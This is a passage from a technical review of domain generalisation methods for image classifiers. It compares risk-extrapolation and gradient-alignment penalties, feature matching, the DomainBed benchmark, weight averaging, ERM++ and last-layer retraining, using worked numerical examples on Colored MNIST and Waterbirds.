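This also protects against any mixture of the source domains, since the loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst domain. But in Colored MNIST the worst source loss is 0.325 for colour and 0.375 for shape, so GroupDRO still selects colour.

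Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extend the range of domains by allowing negative weights in the mixture. If the domain where colour is right 90% of the time gets a weight of −7 and the one where it is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 8, colour is right 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10% of the time in the mixture, as in the test domain. The colour predictor's loss on this mixture is 8 × 0.325 − 7 × 0.185 = 1.305. The gap between the two source losses is therefore enough to predict the failure at test time, as long as the new domain continues the trend between the old ones.

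Their simpler method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the losses:

L₁(θ) + … + Lₙ(θ) + β · Var(L₁(θ), …, Lₙ(θ)).

If the losses are equal, extrapolating from them in any direction gives the same value. The variance of the losses is 0.07² = 0.0049 for colour and zero for shape, so a large enough β makes the model use shape. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST, increasing β made performance more even across domains as the network learned to ignore colour. A β of 100 gave the lowest worst-domain loss in training, so GroupDRO would have stopped there. Increasing β further raised the source losses, which Krueger and colleagues say can be necessary for good performance on new domains.

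V-REx has trouble when some domains are noisier than others, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. In Arjovsky and colleagues' regression problem, the correct predictor, X₁, has a mean squared error of 10 in one source domain and 20 in the other, because the noise in Y differs. The shortcut X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1, so predicting Y = X₂ has an error of 1 in both. V-REx would choose the shortcut at any β, because its losses are lower and equal across the two domains. IRM avoids this particular mistake, since the best coefficient for X₁ alone is 1 in both domains, however noisy they are.

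Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, also criticise V-REx for lacking a theoretical justification. They change its penalty slightly and derive a scheme for tuning the penalty weight.

### Comparing gradients across domains

A penalty can also compare the domain gradients. Koyama and Yamaguchi's method, IGA (inter-gradient alignment), adds their variance to the average loss L:

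L(θ) + λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²,

where gᵢ is the gradient of domain i and ḡ is the averaged gradient.

At the first step of a linear model of Colored MNIST, the pull towards colour is 0.8 in one domain and 0.6 in the other, while the pull towards shape is 0.5 in both. The signs agree for both features, so a sign mask lets both through. The inner product that Fish rewards is larger for colour (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48) than for shape (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The variance that IGA penalises is 0.1² = 0.01 for colour and zero for shape, so IGA can detect that colour varies in strength, which can't be detected by comparing signs alone.

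Whether the model then drops colour depends on λ. If u is the weight on shape and v the weight on colour, the IGA penalty with squared loss works out as

0.01 · (1 − u/2)² + 0.0025 · v².

The second term shrinks the weight on colour. The first term is the variance of the gradient for the colour weight, and it falls as shape accounts for more of the label, so it increases the weight on shape. Training from zero with small steps ends at these weights:

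| Method | Weight on shape | Weight on colour |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| AND-mask, τ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| IGA, λ = 20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| IGA, λ = 100 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

The AND-mask blocks colour only once the two domains' gradients for its weight have opposite signs, and by then colour already dominates. With IGA, shape decides the prediction when λ is above 20. A very large λ pushes the weight on shape towards 2, four times its best value. Accuracy would stay at 75% in every domain, but the squared loss would be much worse. The penalty isn't zero even at the correct shape-only model (u = 0.5, v = 0), because the two domains' upward pulls on the colour weight still differ, at 0.6 and 0.45.

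Fishr, which Rame and colleagues proposed in 2021, computes how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each domain, for every parameter, and penalises differences in this variance between domains. At the first step of the same model, the variance for colour is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 in one domain and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 in the other, while for shape it is 0.75 in both, so Fishr can also detect colour. At this step it would miss a cue that exactly reversed between domains, since pulls of 0.6 and −0.6 both give a variance of 0.64.

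Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, compare Hessians as well. Computing them for a whole network is too expensive, so they use only the last layer, which turns features into class scores. Their theorem considers every last layer whose source loss is within ε of the minimum, and asks how much further above its own minimum the loss on a new domain could be. For small ε, the extra loss is at most about

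(ε/μ) · ‖H_new − H_source‖,

where μ is a lower limit on the curvature of the source loss. (They state the bound with a distance δ = 2ε/μ, but their proof gives δ² = 2ε/μ, which leads to the form here.) If a single parameter has curvature 1 in the source domain and 3 in the new one, a model 0.01 above the source minimum is 0.03 above the minimum in the new domain, so the extra loss is 0.02.

The theorem assumes that both domains have the same best last layer. This is false when the features include a shortcut. In Colored MNIST, for example, the best weight on colour is positive in the source domains and negative in the test domain. The features must therefore already exclude the shortcut, or training must remove it by other means. For this reason, Hemati and colleagues align the gradients of the source domains as well as their Hessians.

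Their analysis also shows that V-REx compares losses across domains, while Fish and IGA compare gradients, which in the last layer contain the prediction error and the error multiplied by each feature. The Hessian contains predicted probabilities, multiplied by features and by products of features. These terms don't depend directly on the labels, but they too shrink as predictions become confident, so Hessian alignment provides little training signal once the model fits the training set with near certainty.

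### Matching the features themselves

CORAL and DANN are older methods that compare features across domains without using the labels. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features. DANN, the domain-adversarial training that failed on Parascandolo and colleagues' spirals, trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the main network to produce features that make this prediction fail.

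Either method can keep a shortcut whose distribution is the same in every domain. In Colored MNIST, half the images in each domain are red and half are green, so colour alone has the same distribution everywhere, as does shape alone. A representation with both features differs between domains, because the correlation between colour and shape is 0.4 in one and 0.3 in the other. A strong CORAL penalty therefore favours keeping only one feature, and colour gives the lower average loss (0.255, against 0.375 for shape).

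Matching features also causes harm when the classes have different frequencies in different domains. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a class that makes up half of one domain and 90% of another. A model with matched features has to predict the class equally often in both. If it predicts it half the time, it can be right on at most 60% of the second domain: the half that it assigns to the common class, plus the 10% that belong to the other class. (They give a limit of 20%, which doesn't follow from these proportions.)

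Matching the features separately within each class avoids both problems in these examples, because among images with the same label, the distribution of colour differs between source domains but the distribution of shape doesn't. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that such methods could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, but point out that they fail if, for instance, some digits become more common within a class.

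### Predictors that pass the test without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues found a case in which IRMv1 accepts a predictor that uses colour. They changed the numbers so that shape matches the label 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two source domains and 10% at test. Suppose that shape indicates +1. The predictions are then:

| Method | Colour also indicates +1 | Colour indicates −1 | Test loss |
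|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends more on colour than ERM does and has a higher test loss. All three predictors still predict the label that shape indicates, so their accuracy is 90% in every domain and only their confidence differs.

The IRMv1 penalty tests only whether a domain would benefit from scaling every prediction by the same factor. In the IRMv1 predictor, a domain would benefit from raising some predictions and lowering others, but these effects cancel when one factor applies to all of them. They cancel for every strength of the colour cue, so adding source domains doesn't make the penalty detect the dependence on colour. As λ grows, the solution moves steadily from the ERM predictor towards the IRMv1 predictor and depends more on colour.

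The failure occurs only when the invariant feature is fairly reliable. With squared loss, and among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, the extra solutions exist only if shape matches the label at least about 85% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST, shape matches the label 75% of the time, so IRMv1 has the same solution as exact IRM. V-REx would also reject the false solution if β were large enough, because that solution's losses differ between the two source domains (0.151 and 0.167). In Kamath and colleagues' neural network experiments, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on the changed problem, not worse, perhaps because training did not reach the exact minimum.

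One-domain cues are a problem for other changes to the objective too. Shi and colleagues observe that IGA is identical to ERM when the ERM solution is optimal in every source domain, because every domain gradient is then zero and so is their variance. Their linear example meets this condition, so the "f2 or f3" model also minimises the IGA objective for any λ.

IRM in its exact form also fails on this example. The f1 rule passes the test, because 86% of inputs with f1 have label 1 in both source domains. But a representation that records f1 and "f2 or f3" also passes, because the proportions with label 1 for its three kinds of input are 0, 0.3 and 1 in both domains. IRM then selects the passing predictor with the lower logistic loss, which is "f2 or f3" at 0.06, compared with 0.20 for f1 alone. V-REx makes the same choice because the two domains have equal losses, and GroupDRO does so because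 the loss is at its minimum in both. Exact invariance across the source domains therefore doesn't rule out a feature that combines a different shortcut from each.

Shi and colleagues argue that their objective is better than IGA's because IGA agrees with ERM. Their objective can favour other solutions during training, but at the ERM solution itself it has no more effect than IGA's.

### Penalties that work against learning

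If the labels are balanced, a network that gives the same output for every image has equal losses in all domains, so it satisfies V-REx without learning anything. If that output is zero, scaling it changes nothing, so the network also satisfies IRMv1. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result, reports this as the most common failure. When the penalty is too heavy relative to the loss, the network converges to a constant output and stays at 50% accuracy. After much tuning, the reproduction reached over 70% on the source domains and over 60% on the test domain, but training remained unstable and depended on the random seed.

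The danger is greater with finite samples, because even a truly invariant feature has slightly different statistics in each dataset. Kamath and colleagues simulated this with three domains in which shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. They changed these rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, and made similarly small changes for colour. Before the changes, IRM's linear version, which IRMv1 approximates, found the shape predictor. Afterwards, only the constant zero predictor satisfied its constraint exactly. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates small differences, so λ must be high enough to exclude the shortcut but low enough to keep the invariant feature.

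A strong shortcut narrows the gap between these limits. Guo, Zhang and colleagues report in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can do much worse when the shortcut is strongly linked to the label. The two-number version of Colored MNIST suggests a reason. If colour matched the label 99% and 98% of the time, it would lower the loss by more than before, but the difference between the domains would be much smaller. For shape alone to beat colour alone, λ would have to exceed about 3,700 instead of 24. Sampling noise in the shape feature would then also add 150 times as much to the objective.

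### Domains that differ in class frequencies and appearance

Salaudeen and Koyejo's own method replaces the requirement of a common classifier with a condition on two sets of features, one for a shared classifier and one for domain-specific classifiers. The two sets must be statistically independent within each class and domain, and together they must keep all the information about the label. They also use the independence condition to select models. On Colored MNIST, this raised the average accuracy to 59.6% and the worst-domain accuracy to 45.1%, far above the other methods' 10% but well below the 75% that shape allows. The condition doesn't determine which classifier gets shape, since swapping shape and colour would satisfy it equally well.

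In 2026, Yeom, Chae and colleagues, in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, turned to domains that differ both in how common each class is and in what it looks like. Wildlife cameras are a natural example, because a new site has different backgrounds and a different mix of species. Their bound on the loss in a held-out domain adds three terms:

- the average loss on the other domains
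- the change in each class's frequency, multiplied by the loss on that class
- the distance between the feature distributions of each class, multiplied by a constant for how quickly the loss can change

The second term implies that a change in class frequencies does little harm if the model is accurate on every class. Making the model accurate on every class is more useful than forcing all domains to have the same overall feature distribution, as CORAL and DANN do. To reduce the third term, the paper's method, RC-ALIGN, pulls each image's features towards the average features of its class in the other domains and away from those of other classes. It holds out one source domain at a time to check that the alignment carries over to that domain.

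Yeom and colleagues report state-of-the-art results, but their theory supports the alignment loss less than they claim. They prove that the distance between class features is at most the sum of the alignment loss, a measure of scatter and the diameter of the feature space. The distance between two distributions can never exceed the diameter of the space that contains them, so this bound holds whatever the alignment loss is. It therefore doesn't show that reducing the loss brings the distributions closer.

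The method also assumes that a class label means the same thing in every domain. If two hospitals applied different criteria to the same kind of slide, aligning their classes would make the model treat similarly slides that the hospitals label differently. No penalty in this family would let a model without information about the hospital match both sets of labels.

### Which cues each method can detect

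The table below shows which methods have a signal that separates each kind of shortcut from an invariant feature. It assumes that the model can't tell which domain an input comes from, since otherwise a reversing cue multiplied by a domain indicator could pass most of these tests. It also assumes that every source domain has its own one-domain cue, as in Shi and colleagues' linear example. "Before convergence" means that the signal disappears once the model fits every source domain as well as possible. The entries for PGrad come from the calculation with constant gradients. GENIE is omitted because it doesn't compare domains.

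| Method | One-domain cue | Varying-strength cue | Reversing cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-mask, SAND-mask, Agr-Sum | Yes | No, or barely | Yes |
| Fish | Before convergence | No | Yes |
| PGrad | Same as ERM | Same as ERM | Same as ERM |
| HeteroSGD with large steps | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient-guided annealing, SAGE | Before convergence | Barely | Yes |
| IRM | No | Yes | Yes |
| V-REx | No | Yes, if noise is equal | Yes, if noise is equal |
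| GroupDRO | No | No | Yes |
| IGA, Fishr, Hessian alignment | Before convergence | Yes | Yes, though Fishr can miss an exact reversal early on |
| CORAL, DANN | No | No | No |
| Feature matching within each class | No | Yes | Yes |

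## The case for keeping empirical risk minimisation

Supporters of ERM argue that a network should first learn every feature that predicts the label, because relying too much on the wrong features is easier to correct afterwards than failing to learn the right ones. Averaging gradients allows the network to learn both shortcuts and invariant features, whereas a mask or penalty may block or shrink both. Supporters also argue that starting weights, training schedule and data affect accuracy on new domains more than any rule for comparing domains does.

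### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight other methods on seven datasets, giving every method the same networks, data augmentation and tuning budget. For each method and held-out domain, they drew 20 random sets of hyperparameters, trained a model with each, and applied three rules for choosing among the results. They ran the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so their error ranges include luck in tuning. This took 45,900 networks. The average accuracies (%) over the seven datasets were:

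| Selection rule | ERM | Best rival | Worst rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 65.5 (GroupDRO) |
| Holding out each source domain in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 61.1 (C-DANN) |
| Oracle (test domain) | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 68.2 (DANN) |

Like CORAL, MMD matches feature distributions across domains. C-DANN is a version of DANN that matches them within each class. No other method beat ERM by more than 0.9 points, and some did much worse on particular datasets. On DomainNet, with training-domain validation, ERM scored 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and GroupDRO 33.7%.

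ERM also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% to 65.5% on OfficeHome. They suspect this was because they used a larger network than most earlier work, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that these might improve the rival methods too, so the comparison under equal conditions is better evidence.

The equal budget slightly favours ERM, because a method with a penalty weight has more settings to explore in the same 20 trials. Averaging over datasets also hides a large difference on Colored MNIST, the only dataset with a deliberate shortcut. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% there and ERM 58.5%. This lead adds 1.7 points to IRM's overall average, but IRM loses most of that on the other datasets, mainly DomainNet. With training-domain validation, all nine methods did equally badly on Colored MNIST,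 scoring about 52%.

Data augmentation can also act against shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as feature removal, since a model trained on altered images learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. For the photographs and drawings, DomainBed crops and flips images at random, shifts their colours and turns one in ten grey. This weakens shortcuts based on colour without comparing domains. It does less against a shortcut based on a meadow, which a network can recognise by its texture, so the benefit depends on whether the chosen alterations match the shortcut.

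### Averaging weights along the training path

Another way to improve ERM is to average the model's weights over many training steps. Suppose training moves a single weight x back and forth between −1 and +1 in a valley where the loss is x². The loss is 1 at both ends and 0 at their average. If the valley in a new domain lies 0.5 further to the right, the two ends have losses of 2.25 and 0.25, while the average has a loss of 0.25. The average does at least as well as either end in both cases, and averaging doesn't require knowing which way the valley will move.

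*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a method for domain generalisation. It starts collecting weights when loss on held-out source data stops falling, averages the weights from every iteration after that, and stops once the loss has stayed above a tolerance for some time. On PACS, the averaged models were in flatter regions of the loss than models trained with ERM or sharpness-aware minimisation. Plots of the loss showed ordinary ERM ending near the edge of a flat region and the average near its centre.

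SWAD's gains over ERM were larger than any in the DomainBed comparison. Cha and colleagues report an average over five datasets of 66.9% for SWAD and 63.3% for ERM. Picking the best earlier method separately for each dataset gives an average of 65.3%. Adding CORAL, which compares domains, raised SWAD's average to 67.3%, a gain of 0.4 points on top of the 3.6 from averaging weights.

Cha and colleagues support their method with an upper bound on the loss in a new domain, which is the sum of three terms:

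- the largest source loss within a distance γ of the current parameters
- half the average divergence between each source domain and the new one
- a term that depends on γ, the size of the model and the number of training examples

A flat solution has a low first term in the bound, because nearby parameters do almost as well. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in two domains. A sketch is easy to tell from a photograph, so the divergence between those domains is close to 2 and the second term is close to 1. The theorem assumes that the loss is at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for such a change of style. The theorem also assumes that one labelling rule holds in every domain.

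Flatness also doesn't distinguish an invariant feature from a shortcut. In Shi and colleagues' linear example, the best model that uses only f1 has a curvature of 0.060 for the weight on f1 and 0.024 for the weight on each private cue. At the "f2 or f3" solution, these fall to 0.021 and almost zero, because confident predictions hardly change when a weight moves a little, so the shortcut solution is flatter by this measure. Averaging weights may make a model more robust to many small changes between domains, but it provides no way to identify a shortcut.

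### A stronger baseline and better starting weights

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, combined weight averaging with several other changes to ordinary training. They used the ResNet-50 image classifier, as DomainBed does, and measured how far the average accuracy over five datasets fell from 68.9% when they removed each part:

| Part removed | Purpose | Accuracy without it (%) |
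|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Averages the weights from the whole run | 65.9 |
| Better starting weights | Replaces the standard ImageNet weights with a more robust set | 67.6 |
| Retraining on all source data | Returns the validation images to the training set once the schedule is fixed | 67.7 |
| Unfrozen batch normalisation | Normalises features with statistics from the current batch | 68.3 |
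| Automatic training length | Continues until validation accuracy stops improving | 68.4 |
| Warm start | Trains the new last layer before changing the pretrained features | 68.7 |

Weight averaging matters most here too. (In that row, the printed PACS score is 72.3%, but the row's average is consistent with 82.3%, so 72.3% is probably a misprint.) Teterwak and colleagues suggest that averaging the weights also keeps the model closer to its pretrained starting point, which would preserve features that don't help reduce the loss on the source domains.

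In the ERM++ comparison, the ERM baseline scored 64.2%, and the best earlier combination of methods, SWAD with MIRO, scored 68.1%. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, and neither method tries to find features on which the source domains agree. With the standard starting weights, ERM++ scored 67.6%, slightly below SWAD with MIRO, so its lead depends on better pretraining. Adding MIRO to ERM++ raised the average to 69.4%, a smaller gain than MIRO had brought to plain ERM.

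The choice of starting weights can matter more than the choice among DomainBed's nine methods, whose average accuracies differed by less than two points under training-domain validation. Four sets of ResNet-50 weights gave average accuracies from 62.3% to 68.4%. The worst set had higher ImageNet accuracy than the best (80.4% against 79.0%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which weights will generalise best. Teterwak and colleagues chose the best set by comparing results on the held-out domains, which gives ERM++ some of the advantage of oracle selection.

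ERM++ did better when it started from a network pretrained on a dataset larger than ImageNet. Teterwak and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It averaged 65.3% with ImageNet pretraining, 76.9% with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, and 78.6% with DINOv2, which learned from 142 million curated images without labels. Dataset size doesn't explain the whole difference, since DINOv2 did better than CLIP with fewer images.

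On PACS, CLIP scored 96.1% without training on the source domains and 96.2% after ERM++ training, so the way training combines the domain gradients contributes almost nothing to the PACS score. On the TerraIncognita camera traps, training raised CLIP's accuracy from 23.1% to 59.5%. Some of the benefit of pretraining may come from test images that resemble the pretraining data. But DINOv2 also beat the ResNet-50 by 6.7 points on satellite images, which are less like typical web images. CLIP gained almost nothing on them.

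### Features that a model has learned but outweighs

Benchmark scores don't show whether a model has stopped using a shortcut or whether it ever learned the invariant feature. Consider an animal classifier where shape is the invariant feature and background is the shortcut. If the layers before the last one don't encode shape, no choice of last layer can recover it. If they do, the model may still fail because the last layer gives more weight to the background. Researchers can tell these two cases apart by freezing the earlier layers and fitting a new last layer on data where background and label are unrelated.

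*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard version, 95% of the 4,795 training images have a background that matches the bird, and the rarest combination of bird and background has 56 images.

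They first trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on versions with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested it on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives the accuracy (%) on the worst group:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% matching | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% matching | 38.4 | 94.0 |
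| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the model trained without any mismatched backgrounds classified the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that an image's score was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If a waterbird contributes +2 and a land background −3, the total is −1 and the model predicts "landbird", although the bird's score alone would have given the correct label.

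Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy even without any shortcut, as the last row of the table shows. A model trained only on grey backgrounds can't have learned to associate water with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was only 75.2%.

The ResNet-50's bird features might have come from pretraining, since ImageNet contains many birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed a harder object that determined the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Retraining the last layer on balanced data still gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched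 the label in 99% or 95% of training images, retraining worked almost as well as possible for all three kinds of object.

These experiments limit what gradient starvation can explain, because a few exceptions to the shortcut were enough for these networks to learn the invariant feature. The feature was unavailable to a new last layer only when the shortcut was very easy and had no exceptions, and the object was difficult.

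Kirichenko and colleagues then used the test as a remedy. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above GroupDRO's 91.4%, while mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. For recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

Retraining the last layer was less effective against a preference for texture over shape, where reweighting existing features was not enough. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed shape in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such images.

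### Are the features good enough for a new domain?

Waterbirds tests familiar backgrounds in rare combinations rather than new domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) applied a similar test to DomainBed in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the source domains, froze its features, and fitted a new linear classifier on labelled images from all domains, including the test domain, which they call "cheating". They then evaluated the classifier on other images from the test domain.

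The cheating classifier was about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on every domain, though it was about five points behind on a few. Because a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can fit a lot on its own, Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the test on the original pretrained features. The results were not reliably good, so training on the source domains must have improved the features. They conclude that the main obstacle is finding a robust classifier.

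This is weaker evidence about invariant features than the Waterbirds test. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted their classifier on data in which the shortcut was useless, so it could score well only by using features of the bird. A classifier fitted on the test domain can also learn that domain's own shortcuts. If colour had the opposite meaning there, as in Colored MNIST, the classifier could learn this reversal from labelled examples. The experiment shows that ERM features contain enough information for a new domain, but not that this information is invariant. The classifier also had access to 80% of the images in each domain, so the experiment doesn't establish how few labelled examples would be enough.

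Rosenfeld and colleagues also propose DARE, a method that needs no data from the new domain. It rescales the frozen features separately in each source domain so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then fits one linear classifier to all domains. The classifier must assign every class the same probability when given a source domain's average features, so that a shift in the average doesn't favour one class. For a new domain, DARE uses the average of the source rescalings.

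On average over held-out domains, DARE beat ordinary ERM on the same features by 3.2 points on OfficeHome, 2.3 on DomainNet and 1.0 on PACS, but did 0.2 points worse on VLCS. These gains are only a small part of what the cheating classifier gained. ERM adjusted for the different sizes of the domains also achieved about four fifths of the improvement on DomainNet, though it doesn't look for invariant features.

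IRM and GroupDRO did better when they trained only a linear classifier on ERM's features than they did in the original DomainBed study, which trained whole networks. On DomainNet, both then had higher average accuracy than ordinary ERM. Their poor results there when training whole networks may therefore come from learning worse features or from harder optimisation. This supports using ERM to learn the features and comparing domains, if at all, only to decide how to weight those features.

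### Background features that don't predict the label

In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) challenge the idea that ERM's features are good enough. They prove that a network can learn background features uncorrelated with the label, even when other features predict the label perfectly. Their proof is for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise.

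Each unit tends to become active for one class and inactive for the other. An inactive unit gets no gradient, so the two classes no longer cancel. Suppose that both classes are equally common, a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in each, and a unit is active for 90% of one class and 10% of the other. If activity doesn't depend on the background, the pull on the unit's weight for that feature is proportional to

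½ · (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.2.

In a linear network, every unit is always active, so the pull is ½ · (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks avoid the problem almost entirely.

The background then helps switch on the units that detect the object. If the background changes in a new domain, these units become less active and the object's signal weakens. In the theorem, the training loss approaches zero while the loss on new data stays high. The theorem assumes an extreme change, in which every background feature reverses its sign.

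This problem counts against ERM's features, but it isn't a reason to mask gradients. If the source domains have similar backgrounds, the pull has the same sign in all of them, so a sign mask wouldn't remove it. Removing correlations between background and label wouldn't help either, because the mechanism works without them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training a network to reproduce good features is enough to make it robust. They trained new networks to match the features of pretrained models such as CLIP on the training images, then fitted linear classifiers to both sets of features. The copies were about as accurate as the originals on familiar data. They measured robustness as how much better each model did on shifted data than a standard model with the same accuracy on familiar data. On the ImageNet-based tests, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between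 standard and pretrained models, and they did worse on camera traps and DomainNet.

This result and that of the cheating experiment can both hold. A new domain may change the features so much that the old classifier fails, but still leave enough information for a classifier trained on labels from that domain. In the extreme case, a unit switches off completely and its information is lost unless other units carry it.

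Zhang and colleagues conjecture that diverse pretraining makes background features combine more linearly with object features. The additive scores on Waterbirds fit this idea, since changing the background shifted the total score without hiding the bird's contribution. The paper offers some preliminary evidence but no proof.

### What the corrections need to know

Last-layer retraining needs images in which the shortcut fails, labelled for both the shortcut and the class. Domain generalisation supplies domain labels, which may not identify the shortcut. In Shi and colleagues' linear example, no source input has f2 and the label 0, so no resampling of the source data could make f2 uninformative. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a 2023 extension by Qiu and colleagues that avoids most group labels by giving more weight to held-out examples with high loss. This method still requires some examples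 in which the shortcut fails.

The cheating classifier needs labels from the new domain. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes a way to manage with unlabelled examples, provided that a predictor based on invariant features already exists. In Colored MNIST, shape is right 75% of the time in every domain, so its predictions can serve as imperfect labels. If colour matches the true label in a proportion c of the new images, and shape and colour are independent among images with the same label, colour agrees with the shape predictor in a proportion

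0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c.

An observed agreement of 30% then gives c = 0.1. By reversing how it uses colour, the model can be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% if it discarded colour and used shape alone. But ERM doesn't supply the separate shape predictor, so this approach still depends on a method that can find invariant features.

In *Domain Generalization*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) keep the averaged objective but give the model a description of the domain as an additional input. Their main concern is posterior drift, where the same input should get different labels in different domains. Suppose one group of readers calls a sentence positive 90% of the time and an equally large group calls it negative 90% of the time. A classifier is wrong half the time without the group as an input, and only 10% of the time with it. The method needs a description of the new domain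 that is informative about how its labels differ.

Zhu and colleagues argue that ERM has been hard to beat mainly because researchers usually test it under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. A single classifier can then work in every domain, and the domain description adds nothing to the best possible accuracy. But shortcuts can still occur under covariate shift. The cow on a beach is an example of covariate shift, since its correct label is the same as in a pasture.

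## Whether agreement between training domains marks a feature that will hold elsewhere

Methods that compare source domains all look for some kind of agreement between them. The AND-mask looks for gradients with the same sign, Fish and SAGE for gradients that point the same way, and IRM for one classifier that is best in every source domain. These methods need agreeing gradients to be a sign of invariant features. That doesn't follow from the usual argument, that invariant features produce agreeing gradients, because other features could produce them too.

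In Colored MNIST, the gradient for colour has the same sign in both source domains, but colour's link to the label does not hold elsewhere. Penalties such as V-REx can detect colour only because it matches the label at different rates in the two source domains (90% and 80%). If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both, its pull would be 0.7 in each, and comparing gradients, losses or best classifiers could not distinguish it from an invariant feature. An invariant feature must also keep its link to the label in unseen domains, which training cannot check.

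### Agreement by chance

A gradient component with a random sign in each of n source domains passes a full sign mask with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. This is one in two for Colored MNIST, which leaves two domains for training, one in four for most DomainBed datasets, which leave three, and one in sixteen for DomainNet, which leaves five.

The harm depends on how many components carry a real signal. Suppose a tenth carry a signal that all domains share and always agree, while the rest are random. With three domains, 10% of components pass because of the signal and 22.5% pass by chance, so more than two thirds of those that pass are noise. With ten domains, less than 2% of those that pass are noise.

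Minibatches make a shared signal harder to recognise. If an invariant feature's gradient has a mean of 0.1 across images and a standard deviation of 1, the average gradient over a batch of 32 images has the right sign about 71% of the time. All three domains then agree in sign in about 39% of steps, not far above the 25% expected from noise. Larger batches would raise the 39% towards 100% but leave the 25% unchanged, because a sign mask ignores how small a gradient is.

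The random gradient components that pass the mask at one step often have the opposite sign at another, so much of their effect cancels during training. Chance correlations in the dataset are more harmful. A background texture unrelated to the label will still be slightly correlated with it in any finite set of images. With three source domains, there is a one in four chance that the correlation has the same sign in all of them. The mask then tends to pass the texture's gradient throughout training, always in the same direction.

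Wang and colleagues address noise within a domain with PGrad-B, the PGrad variant that treats smaller batches as extra domains. Its accuracy averaged 65.3% on five DomainBed datasets, against 64.7% for PGrad. This fits the idea that noise within domains matters, but PGrad-B also extracts directions from a longer path, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gain.

Cosine similarity between whole gradients is less prone to chance agreement. For two random vectors with d independent components of similar size, its magnitude is typically about 1/√d, or 0.0002 for a network with 25 million parameters. But a single number for the whole gradient can't show which features the domains agree on.

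### Alignment and test accuracy

Fish aligned the domain gradients more closely than PGrad but was no more accurate, so Wang and colleagues conclude that alignment is not a sufficient indicator of generalisation. One such case is enough to show this, but it doesn't show that alignment is useless, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

Wang and colleagues suggest that how steady the alignment between domain gradients is may matter more than how high it is. In PGrad's training, the curve of cosine similarity between these gradients became smooth after about 3,000 steps, and test accuracy was higher from then on. They see the same pattern early in the Fish run. However, a curve can also become smooth because training is settling down, which could raise accuracy by itself.

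Cosine similarity is also hard to compare between methods, because it depends on how close training is to a minimum. At a minimum of the average loss, the averaged gradient is zero, so the domain gradients add up to zero. With two domains, they must then be exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1, unless both are zero. With n gradients of equal length, the average similarity between pairs is

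−1/(n − 1),

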